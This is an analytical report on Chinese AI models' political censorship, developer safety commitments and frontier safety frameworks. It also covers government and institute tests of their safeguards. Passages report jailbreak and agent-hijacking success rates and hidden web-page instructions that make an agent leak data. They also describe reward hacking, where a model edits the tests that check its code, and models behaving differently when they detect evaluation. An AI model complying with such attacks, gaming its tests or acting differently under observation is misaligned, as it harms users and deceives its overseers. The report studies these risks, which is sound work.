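Their two AI judges recognised refusals reliably, agreeing closely with each other and matching human coders on a sample of 480 answers. Bias is harder to judge than refusal. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* uses a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored text with 91% accuracy, so it misjudges about one text in eleven.

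CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party talking points as the American models did. That figure depends on CAISI's decisions about which statements counted as talking points and which of those were misleading. A denial of the Tiananmen massacre is plainly false, but an answer about China's war with Vietnam in the 1970s, another subject on the list, is harder to judge. CAISI also has an institutional stake in the results. In the press release, the commerce secretary said that they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Independent researchers should repeat the test with their own list, although his comment does not make the scores wrong.

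Studies disagree about how much the language of a prompt affects a model's answers. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of official talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CEIAS found official framing in 59% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, reports nearly identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The disagreement may be partly because the studies tested different things. A hosted chatbot may have a filter that works in every language, while CAISI tested a downloaded copy of Kimi that had no filter.

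### Could the Chinese web explain it?

Decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese-language web, and state media make up much of what remains. A model trained on this material could absorb official views without any instruction from its developer. This also happens to some extent with American models. Fortune (2026) describes a Nature study of Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open training dataset, and says the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

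Censored web data explains slanted answers better than it explains refusals. Pan and Xu found that models generally refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that the difference between Chinese and American models was larger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none of the questions even in Chinese. If censored data were the main cause of refusals, the language of the question should matter more than the developer's country.

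Some refusals may occur only because the training data lacked information about the person in the question. But helping with a petition does not require banned facts. Kimi could help organise one in Canada but would not do so in China, and an instruction or a filter is a more natural explanation for this than gaps in the data.

If the mainland web caused the slant, the slant should be stronger in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in the Traditional script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) turns Chinese-language news articles into neutral questions without names, dates or places, and asks them in both scripts and in English.

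### Stability and the developers' own aims

The best evidence that the models reflect the state's concern for stability is which requests they refuse most. Liu and colleagues compared requests that only expressed an opinion with requests to organise people.

| Request to a Chinese model | Expresses an opinion | Organises people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
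| Opposes the government | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The models refused to organise support for the government more often than they refused to help criticise it. A developer who cared only about flattering officials would have produced the opposite result. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to organise. American models also refused requests to organise more often than requests to criticise, but the difference was about half as large.

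The models are less selective than those censors. They refused about 42% of requests for criticism of the government that didn't involve organising people. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to classify how far each request could mobilise people, rather than carry it out. Three models completed this task, and they correctly labelled this kind of criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. A likely reason for the extra refusals is that a developer risks more by letting a forbidden answer through than by blocking an acceptable one, although the registration test also limits unnecessary refusals.

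This evidence reveals much less about what the developers want. A founder who believes in the Party's message and one who only wants the CAC's approval could train the same model. BaiChuan refused six times as many questions as ChatGLM, which suggests that developers have some discretion. Kimi K2 Thinking's low scores in English, Spanish and Arabic are easier to explain if its developer was satisfying a domestic regulator than if it was trying to spread official views abroad. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 15.9% in English, which fits the first explanation less well.

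The tuning instructions would be better evidence than more test questions. Each company files its labelling rules at registration, and comparing them with the official standard would show where a developer went further than required. However, neither the companies nor the CAC routinely publishes these rules.

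## Safety commitments, and tests of the models' safeguards

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the risks it considered intolerable and explain how it tested for them. Signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not control those risks.

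The Chinese signatories had still not fulfilled these commitments in late 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

### Promises made at home

Chinese companies have made most of their safety promises through the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body within CAICT.

| Date | Commitments | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | General AI safety | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent |
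| July 2025 | Renewal, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation | DeepSeek did not take part |
| February 2026 | Safety of AI agents | 13 companies |

In December 2024 the companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), protect their data and infrastructure, reveal more about their models and research frontier risks. AI Frontiers finds these promises very close to the Seoul commitments. They are all voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks little more than embarrassment.

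The companies renewed their promises under the new China AI Safety and Development Association. DeepSeek was notably absent, but this is weak evidence that its policy changed, since a company can miss a renewal without withdrawing its original promise.

The agent commitments came as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, was spreading rapidly in China. On February 5 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions carried high security risks. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The alliance then began testing the cloud platforms that host the agent. Testing these platforms could reach many users at once, but it misses anyone who runs the agent on their own machine.

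### Who has published a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework turns a general promise into rules for particular models. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three developers planned tests to bring out a model's full capabilities and decided in advance when to run them. They also set conditions for halting development or deployment if their protections proved too weak.

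At least 12 companies worldwide had such frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Few of China's leading developers appear to have one.

- **Shanghai AI Laboratory** published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It is the clearest Chinese example.
- **Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek** had published none by June 3, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).
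- **ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun** are not in that index, so its finding does not extend to them.

The Shanghai framework sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and a "red line" marks a danger that the developer should not tolerate. Below the yellow line, the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer has to strengthen its protections and control who can use the model. Above the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both.

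The laboratory and Concordia AI applied these rules to recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. They found that no model had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, though newer models have made the cyberattack result out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, adds practical ways to reduce the risks.

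The framework's main weakness is that the Shanghai laboratory can promise to suspend only its own InternLM models, not Kimi or Qwen, which have far more users.

### What auditors find in public documents

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its July 2026 index, it collected public documents on nine companies and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators. Five of the companies also answered its survey, of which only Zhipu was Chinese. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI).

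| Area | Anthropic | Meta | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D- |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **D+** | **D-** | **D-** | **F** |

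Zhipu and Alibaba got their best scores on current harms, an area that includes benchmark tests of model behavior, and they beat Meta there. They did much worse on risk assessment and governance, where a company has to show its procedures. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F after the previous edition. Zhipu's fall is a little surprising, because the *AI Safety Index* (2025) had credited it with sharing more about how it assessed risks. The newer edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of the change.

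The choice of indicators puts Chinese companies at some disadvantage. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary acts, such as signing the European Union's code of practice, answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. None of them covers the Chinese alliance's commitments. Including those commitments would hardly improve the worst grades, though, because signing them does not meet the need for a published risk assessment.

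A published framework does not guarantee good conduct either. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous threshold, though outsiders could see the pledges change.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents that could carry out many kinds of task. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each in public documents and demonstrations, and a second researcher checked every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

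Five of the 30 agents came from companies incorporated in China, and the researchers found a safety framework for one of the five. Five products are too few to measure an industry, and public safety information was often missing for the full group too. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries had none.

### Work that companies don't publish

Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they could find no public information, and "none" only when they confirmed that something did not exist. A Chinese developer may therefore have safety rules that no auditor has seen. It certainly has some unpublished paperwork, since registration requires it to send the CAC its test questions and assessment report.

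Alibaba is good evidence for this reply. In April 2025 it and a standards institute under the industry ministry published a long account of the company's safety work. The company said it attacked its own models extensively before release, and described two systems it had built to do this. It also screened questions and answers, and assigned more oversight to applications in sensitive industries. But AI Safety in China found that the account dealt mostly with Chinese regulations and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

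The reply works less well for the Seoul commitments, because the companies promised to publish their frameworks. A secret framework might make a model safer, but keeping it secret would still break that promise. Outsiders also could not tell whether the company had followed its own rules or changed them shortly before a release.

ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department has the same rank as Seed, which builds the company's models. Its leader, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team, and its reported work includes finding and cleaning data, generating synthetic data and checking quality. This work could make models safer, but the description includes no work on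 dangerous capabilities and no power to delay a model.

DeepSeek has disclosed methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns during training to get rewards without doing the task, for example by changing the test that is supposed to check its code. Concordia AI covered these methods in the October 15 issue of AI Safety in China.

Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control because an agent that cheats on a small task might take harmful shortcuts on a large one. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to prevent it, since customers will not pay for a coding agent that only appears to fix their software. The work therefore shows that DeepSeek has some relevant expertise, but reveals little about how the company would handle a dangerous model.

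### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI publishes the most regular Chinese series of tests for catastrophic risks. Its first report covered models from 15 developers in China and abroad. Concordia AI tested the models for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and gave each one a risk index that combines its dangerous capabilities with the strength of its safeguards.

*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the highest index recorded up to that point had risen over the previous year in all four areas.

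| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

These figures track the riskiest model released so far, so they cannot fall, and a single riskier model raises them even if every other developer improves. The GPT and Claude models, for example, had stayed at low risk in every area, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had shown early spikes in risk followed by some declines.

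In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that developers had improved their safeguards against misuse, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. A likely reason is that safeguards against misuse are easier to check. A regulator, customer or journalist can ask a chatbot for something harmful and see whether it refuses. Few customers would notice if a model behaved differently when it detected a test, and China's registration process does not check for this behavior.

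Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July 2026. It announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The index can rise when models become more capable, even if their safeguards also improve, so these results do not contradict the finding in May. A new version may also include new or harder tests, so adding the severalfold rise to the earlier percentages would be unwise.

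### CAICT's tests

CAICT has tested models against its own safety benchmark since 2024. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invites companies to take part, then issues certificates and publishes results, mostly without naming the models. Developers that expect to do badly can therefore decline to take part, and customers cannot use anonymous results to choose a safer product.

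CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It checked whether the models made mistakes and whether they would help with attacks. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

CAICT found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It judged that 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced methods to bypass their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, AI Safety in China reports.

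These are striking results for an institute under the industry ministry to publish about Chinese companies. Officials therefore had evidence of weak cyber safeguards in 2025, well before Kimi K3 and the debate over export controls.

CAICT gave loss of control much less attention. In the same November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity, and gave loss of control "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Chatbot data leaks ranked higher. The ranking is defensible if officials want to deal with present problems first. But it gives little weight to how long safeguards take to develop, and CAICT itself called for technical preparation and long-term monitoring.

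Version 2.0 of CAICT's benchmark, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

Official Chinese tests also define safety partly in the Party's terms. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points this out in response to the claim that China worries about the same AI risks as Western developers. A good overall safety score could therefore include good marks for political answers. CAICT's coding results are easier to interpret because attack code works the same way under any political system.

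### Tests by the American and British institutes

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

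R1-0528 also repeated more official talking points than any other DeepSeek model in CAISI's political test. The strict control of its political answers evidently did not come with strong protection against misuse.

CAISI had tested the original R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. A former State Department official who led American AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that the government then held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. Both the American and Chinese governments may therefore have tested models without publishing the results.

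In July 2026 CAISI found mixed results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It ran the following tests:

- **Open requests for help with cyberattacks.** CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public techniques for getting round safeguards.
- **Developing an attack step by step.** On ten longer technical tasks without openly malicious wording, GLM-5.2 never refused.
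- **Sensitive biology questions.** GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones. CAISI measured how much detail the answers contained, not whether they were correct.
- **Attempts to hijack an agent.** None of 31 public attacks worked. Attacks that CAISI developed specially took more attempts than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

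The second result is the most worrying because a competent attacker rarely has to state a criminal purpose, and security researchers use the same skills to repair software. A model trained to recognise alarming words can therefore pass the first test and still help with an attack.

CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers run on their own servers, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, so the results aren't fully comparable. These setups reflect how the public can get each model, but they make the results weaker evidence of which developer trained its model more carefully. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, so CAISI regards its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

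For Kimi K3, CAISI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They published their results on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on building attacks from 41 known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target program | No figure given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
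| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulated network attack used in the test. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack, so success there does not mean that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

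K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what they could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An ordinary criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

The gap in capability is also shrinking. UK AISI has studied how far leading open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks, and concludes that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's most advanced capabilities spread without the same safeguards. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, stresses the same conclusion in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*. Unlike UK AISI, Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when people worry about open ones.

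### Where the promises and the results meet

Chinese developers' results match their safety promises most closely in narrow areas that a company can test easily. The Chinese signatories of the 2024 commitments promised to attack their own models to test them, and Alibaba has described doing so. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, which suggests that the company has done serious work on agent security.

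Results were worse for agents as a whole. In early 2026, around the time 13 companies signed the agent commitments, CAICT published its first results of the year for agents that run on users' own devices. The agents seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT did not name the products, so outsiders cannot check whether they belonged to companies that had signed.

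The safety commitments and the test results conflict most sharply over cyberattacks. CAICT tested 15 models in 2025 and found that Chinese coding models would help with attacks, and CAISI found a similar problem in GLM-5.2 a year later. The two institutes work for rival governments and would have reasons to distrust each other's findings, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either institute's results alone.

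Zhipu responded in August 2026 by releasing GLM-5.3 without its weights and giving the most sensitive features only to security partners it had vetted. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay an open release, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Zhipu also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which maintainers could fix before attackers found them.

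This is close to what a frontier safety framework would require, although the Future of Life Institute had found no such framework at Zhipu two months earlier. The case shows that a company can act cautiously without one, but nobody outside Zhipu knows what would have made it keep the weights closed permanently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu admitted it could not control how people changed GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

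Open weights can also help defenders. Axios notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked the company's requests. A stricter GLM might have refused as well. Complying with a technical request is therefore not always a safety failure, even if it looks like one in a table of test results.

Moonshot has moved in the same direction as Zhipu. In late October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. The restrictions may protect users of Moonshot's own service or later models, but the company cannot add them to copies of K3 that people downloaded in July.

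At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, several people told Asia Society that American chip controls made testing harder by leaving laboratories short of computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority. The second explanation seems more important, because the K3 test needed relatively little computing power. Its ten network attacks could use at most 100 million tokens each, or 1 billion in all, a tiny fraction of what Chinese models process on OpenRouter in a week. Expert testers and carefully built simulations are probably scarcer than the chips needed to run a basic test.

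### Who could test a model before release

China has several capable evaluators, most of which belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers, so its member organisations and a few related bodies do the testing.

| Body | Part in evaluation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests for frontier risks, including deception and self-replication | Builds its own models |
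| CAICT | Runs the safety benchmark and certifies products | Relies on companies to volunteer |
| Tsinghua University | Hosts the association and does safety research | Has no regulatory power |
| Beijing-AISI | Researches safety and builds tools, including a security audit for OpenClaw | Has no known power to stop a release |
| Concordia AI | Runs the public risk monitor | Is a private organisation |

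The same people often write the standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group led by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. His deputies include Wei Kai of CAICT and officials from the police ministry's research institute and the national cybersecurity emergency team. At the first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

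This arrangement lets experts turn their tests into standards quickly. It also puts the head of one developer in charge of the group that writes rules for its competitors, so Alibaba or Moonshot might reasonably hesitate to give the Shanghai laboratory an unreleased model.

None of the evaluators in the table is known to have a legal right to demand a test before a model's release. They can download an open-weight model afterwards, when it is too late to stop the release, but earlier testing needs the developer's permission. The CAC can demand tests of public chatbots, but these mainly concern content and do not cover weights published abroad. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who helped to draft the chatbot standard, has said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

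The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers effective evaluation critical for China because Beijing wants to avoid heavier regulation. Voluntary tests can give developers useful warnings, and a company with a good reputation to protect may act on them. But voluntary testing is least reliable in the most important case, when a developer has scheduled the release of a dangerous model and faces a strong competitor.

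The United States has a similar gap. Asia Society notes that no single American agency is responsible for evaluating models or deciding whether they can be released. A presidential order of June 2026 began to create a classified process for testing cyber capabilities, but companies take part voluntarily. CAISI and UK AISI could publish their results on K3 before Moonshot released the weights, but they could not stop the release.

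Chinese scholars have proposed two ways to fill the gap. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University want a permanent centre where officials, companies and safety experts would assess open-source models using one set of methods. The centre would sort the models by capability and by how widely they could spread. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the law to let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of an extremely dangerous AI system, under strict conditions. A complete system would need both expert testing and the power to act on the results.

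Officials could use the proposed export catalogue as a simpler legal basis for requiring independent test results before they license the release of a very large model's weights. But the commerce ministry plans to issue automatic licences for such releases, which would leave no time for a serious test.

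## Interviews, speeches and surveys: Chinese and Western discussion of AI safety compared

Two Asia Society fellows attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and gave different accounts of Chinese thinking on AI safety. Alvin Wang Graylin talked to people at laboratories and others close to the regulators, and concluded that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Paul Triolo, who spoke on a panel and took part in closed-door meetings, found that thinking had changed markedly since the 2025 conference.

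### Two accounts of one conference

The laboratories told Graylin that they follow the government's safety rules and already find them a burden. His contacts near the regulators used "safety" to mean security and control of information, and he found little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. He expects American proposals about loss of control to make no progress in Beijing. He thinks proposals to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons have a better chance.

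Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. He contrasts this with the idea of a conscious or godlike machine. But OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by work, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so the definitions are closer than his contrast suggests. The two sides may differ more over what they expect to happen after AGI is built, because American developers often describe it as a turning point for the whole world.

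Some of the people who complained to him that chip controls hold back testing added that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power. Anyone who wanted looser controls would have reason to tell an American visitor this, whether or not it was true.

Graylin does not say how many people he interviewed or what he asked them, and his sources on safety are anonymous. Laboratory leaders told him they faced no government pressure to close their models, although the commerce ministry had reportedly been discussing limits on foreign access with several developers since June. Graylin suggests that the leaders had not heard about the talks, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the ministry was considering something narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October draft, with its automatic licences for open releases, best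 fits the third explanation. The leaders may also have known about the talks and preferred not to mention them to a foreigner.

Triolo relies more on presentations by institutions. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a system for testing models and agents throughout their development and use. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing had built a set of tests, ForesightSafety Bench, as part of research that extends to catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo concludes that China has largely settled the debate over whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions and is now working out how to divide the work among them.

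Both accounts can be right, because Graylin is mainly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo is describing evaluators and academics. Concern can grow quickly among evaluators without changing how a company like Moonshot decides when to release a model. Graylin notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions, and Triolo accepts that the Shanghai laboratory has no known authority to demand access to a competitor's unreleased model. Triolo is also comparing 2026 with 2025, whereas Graylin describes how much attention the subject gets now.

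At the same conference, journalists from Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, found that many companies cared more about making AI cheaper to run than about building the most powerful models. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told the site that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity in China.

### What founders and researchers say they want

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. His best-known statements come from two interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024. In the second, he said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, which might be two, five or ten years away but would arrive within our lifetimes. He intended to keep his models open because he thought a lead based on secrecy would not last. He also wanted Chinese companies to do original research instead of following American ones. The interview covered hiring, prices and research in much more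 depth than safety.

These interviews are good evidence of Liang's ambitions, but his comments on funding are out of date. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been a shortage of funds, but in 2026 he raised more than 150 billion yuan.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He said that AGI was now a certainty and only a step towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses people and improves itself. That is hard to reconcile with Graylin's finding that Chinese laboratories see AGI as one goal among several. But Wu was also asking customers and investors to believe in a very expensive building programme, so his speech may overstate how ambitious Alibaba's engineers are. Graylin's sources had a reason to understate their aims, since modest ones might reassure an American visitor.

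DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli told the World Internet Conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about AI technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, according to Reuters. He expected AI to threaten jobs within five to ten years and to take over most human work within twenty, and said that technology companies should act as society's defenders. He warned more about unemployment and social disruption than about machines that resist control, so his concern was close to the Party's own worry about stability.

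### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi Jinping gave his first speech to the World AI Conference on July 17, 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists openness as his first point and security as his second. On security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always remain under human control. In the same passage, he opposed stretching the concept of national security, which is how Beijing usually describes American chip controls.

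The English summary leaves out the phrase "loss of control", which Xi used in the speech. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. It compiled its list of Chinese statements to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so the list is unlikely to include evidence to the contrary.

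Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had used the term in January about future technologies in general. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialist comments, she doubts that he meant what Western researchers call misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before, gave human control a wider meaning that included preserving people's own judgment.

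Arcesati sees one hint of concern about flaws in the models themselves, in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks". The hint is weaker than it looks, because the framework TC260 published two months later counted foreign cuts to chip supplies among the risks inherent in AI. An official who speaks of inherent risks may therefore mean unpredictable models or chip shortages.

The idea that people should control AI was already common among Chinese leaders. Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member responsible for science, said in a speech at Davos that safety is like a car's brakes, because a driver who cannot rely on them cannot accelerate with confidence. He also called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, according to AI Safety in China. Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI, and AI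 Safety in China's *Special Edition* found little in his speech that he had not said in 2024. In June 2026, Li warned that people could lose control if governments regulated too late, according to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

Xi's speech was therefore new mainly because it came from him and gave the subject such prominence. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in a list. She thinks Beijing takes the risks of foundation models more seriously now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. She also sees a diplomatic motive, because a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with what others fear.

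### How officials and experts rank the risks

CAICT's November 2025 report contains the most explicit official ranking. It gave loss of control medium-low priority. The table lists all four levels, as summarized in AI Safety in China.

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Less severe, but likely and based on mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
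| Medium-low | Very severe, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Unproven uses, or harm of limited scope | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity, which counts immaturity twice against catastrophes that depend on future models. It considers loss of control unlikely in the near term largely because the technology is immature, and then lowers its priority again under the maturity criterion.

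Four people from CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the CAICT report, according to ChinAI. The report shows a good knowledge of the foreign literature and cites research from Germany and Stanford, so its low ranking of loss of control is hard to attribute to ignorance of the Western argument. It also acknowledges that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

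The CAC has since paid more attention to the subject. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. A warning from the regulator matters more than a think tank's view, but the registration test still lists neither risk.

The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, has published two reports that Zeng Yi led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The first, in November 2025, warned of threats to human survival and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. Official accounts of the conference's main sessions did not address AI safety.

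The second report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), divides the risks into five areas. It identifies criminal misuse, unreliable information and failures in critical systems as the three most pressing. According to the report, catastrophic risks need "forward-looking assessment" because nobody understands well enough what could trigger them.

That ranking looks similar to CAICT's, but the recommendations are much closer to Western safety frameworks. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, Zeng and colleagues want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. They may require the strictest precautions even for a risk that is less urgent today. They list contributors from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, but none from DeepSeek,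 Moonshot or Zhipu. The report does not represent any institution's official position, so the contributors are not committed to its recommendations.

Governments elsewhere do not necessarily put safety first either. The United Nations held its first dialogue on AI governance among all member states in Geneva in July 2026 and received more than 1,500 submissions. According to Asia Society, most groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own AI capacity. The Chinese government's priorities for AI may be closer to those of other governments than to those of Chinese safety researchers.

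### What surveys add

In April 2024, Nick Corvino and a colleague surveyed 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua, the two universities that produce many of China's AI founders. Corvino reported the results in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*

- 78% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society.
- 85% thought that the government should regulate it.
- About 61% believed that AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.
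- Asked about the most likely cause of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

When the students instead ranked their worries about AI itself, surveillance came first and existential risk third, ahead of inequality. Someone could quote this result to show that young Chinese people take the danger seriously, or the earlier one to show that they dismiss it. The earlier question compared AI with nuclear war, while this one compared extinction with other problems AI might cause.

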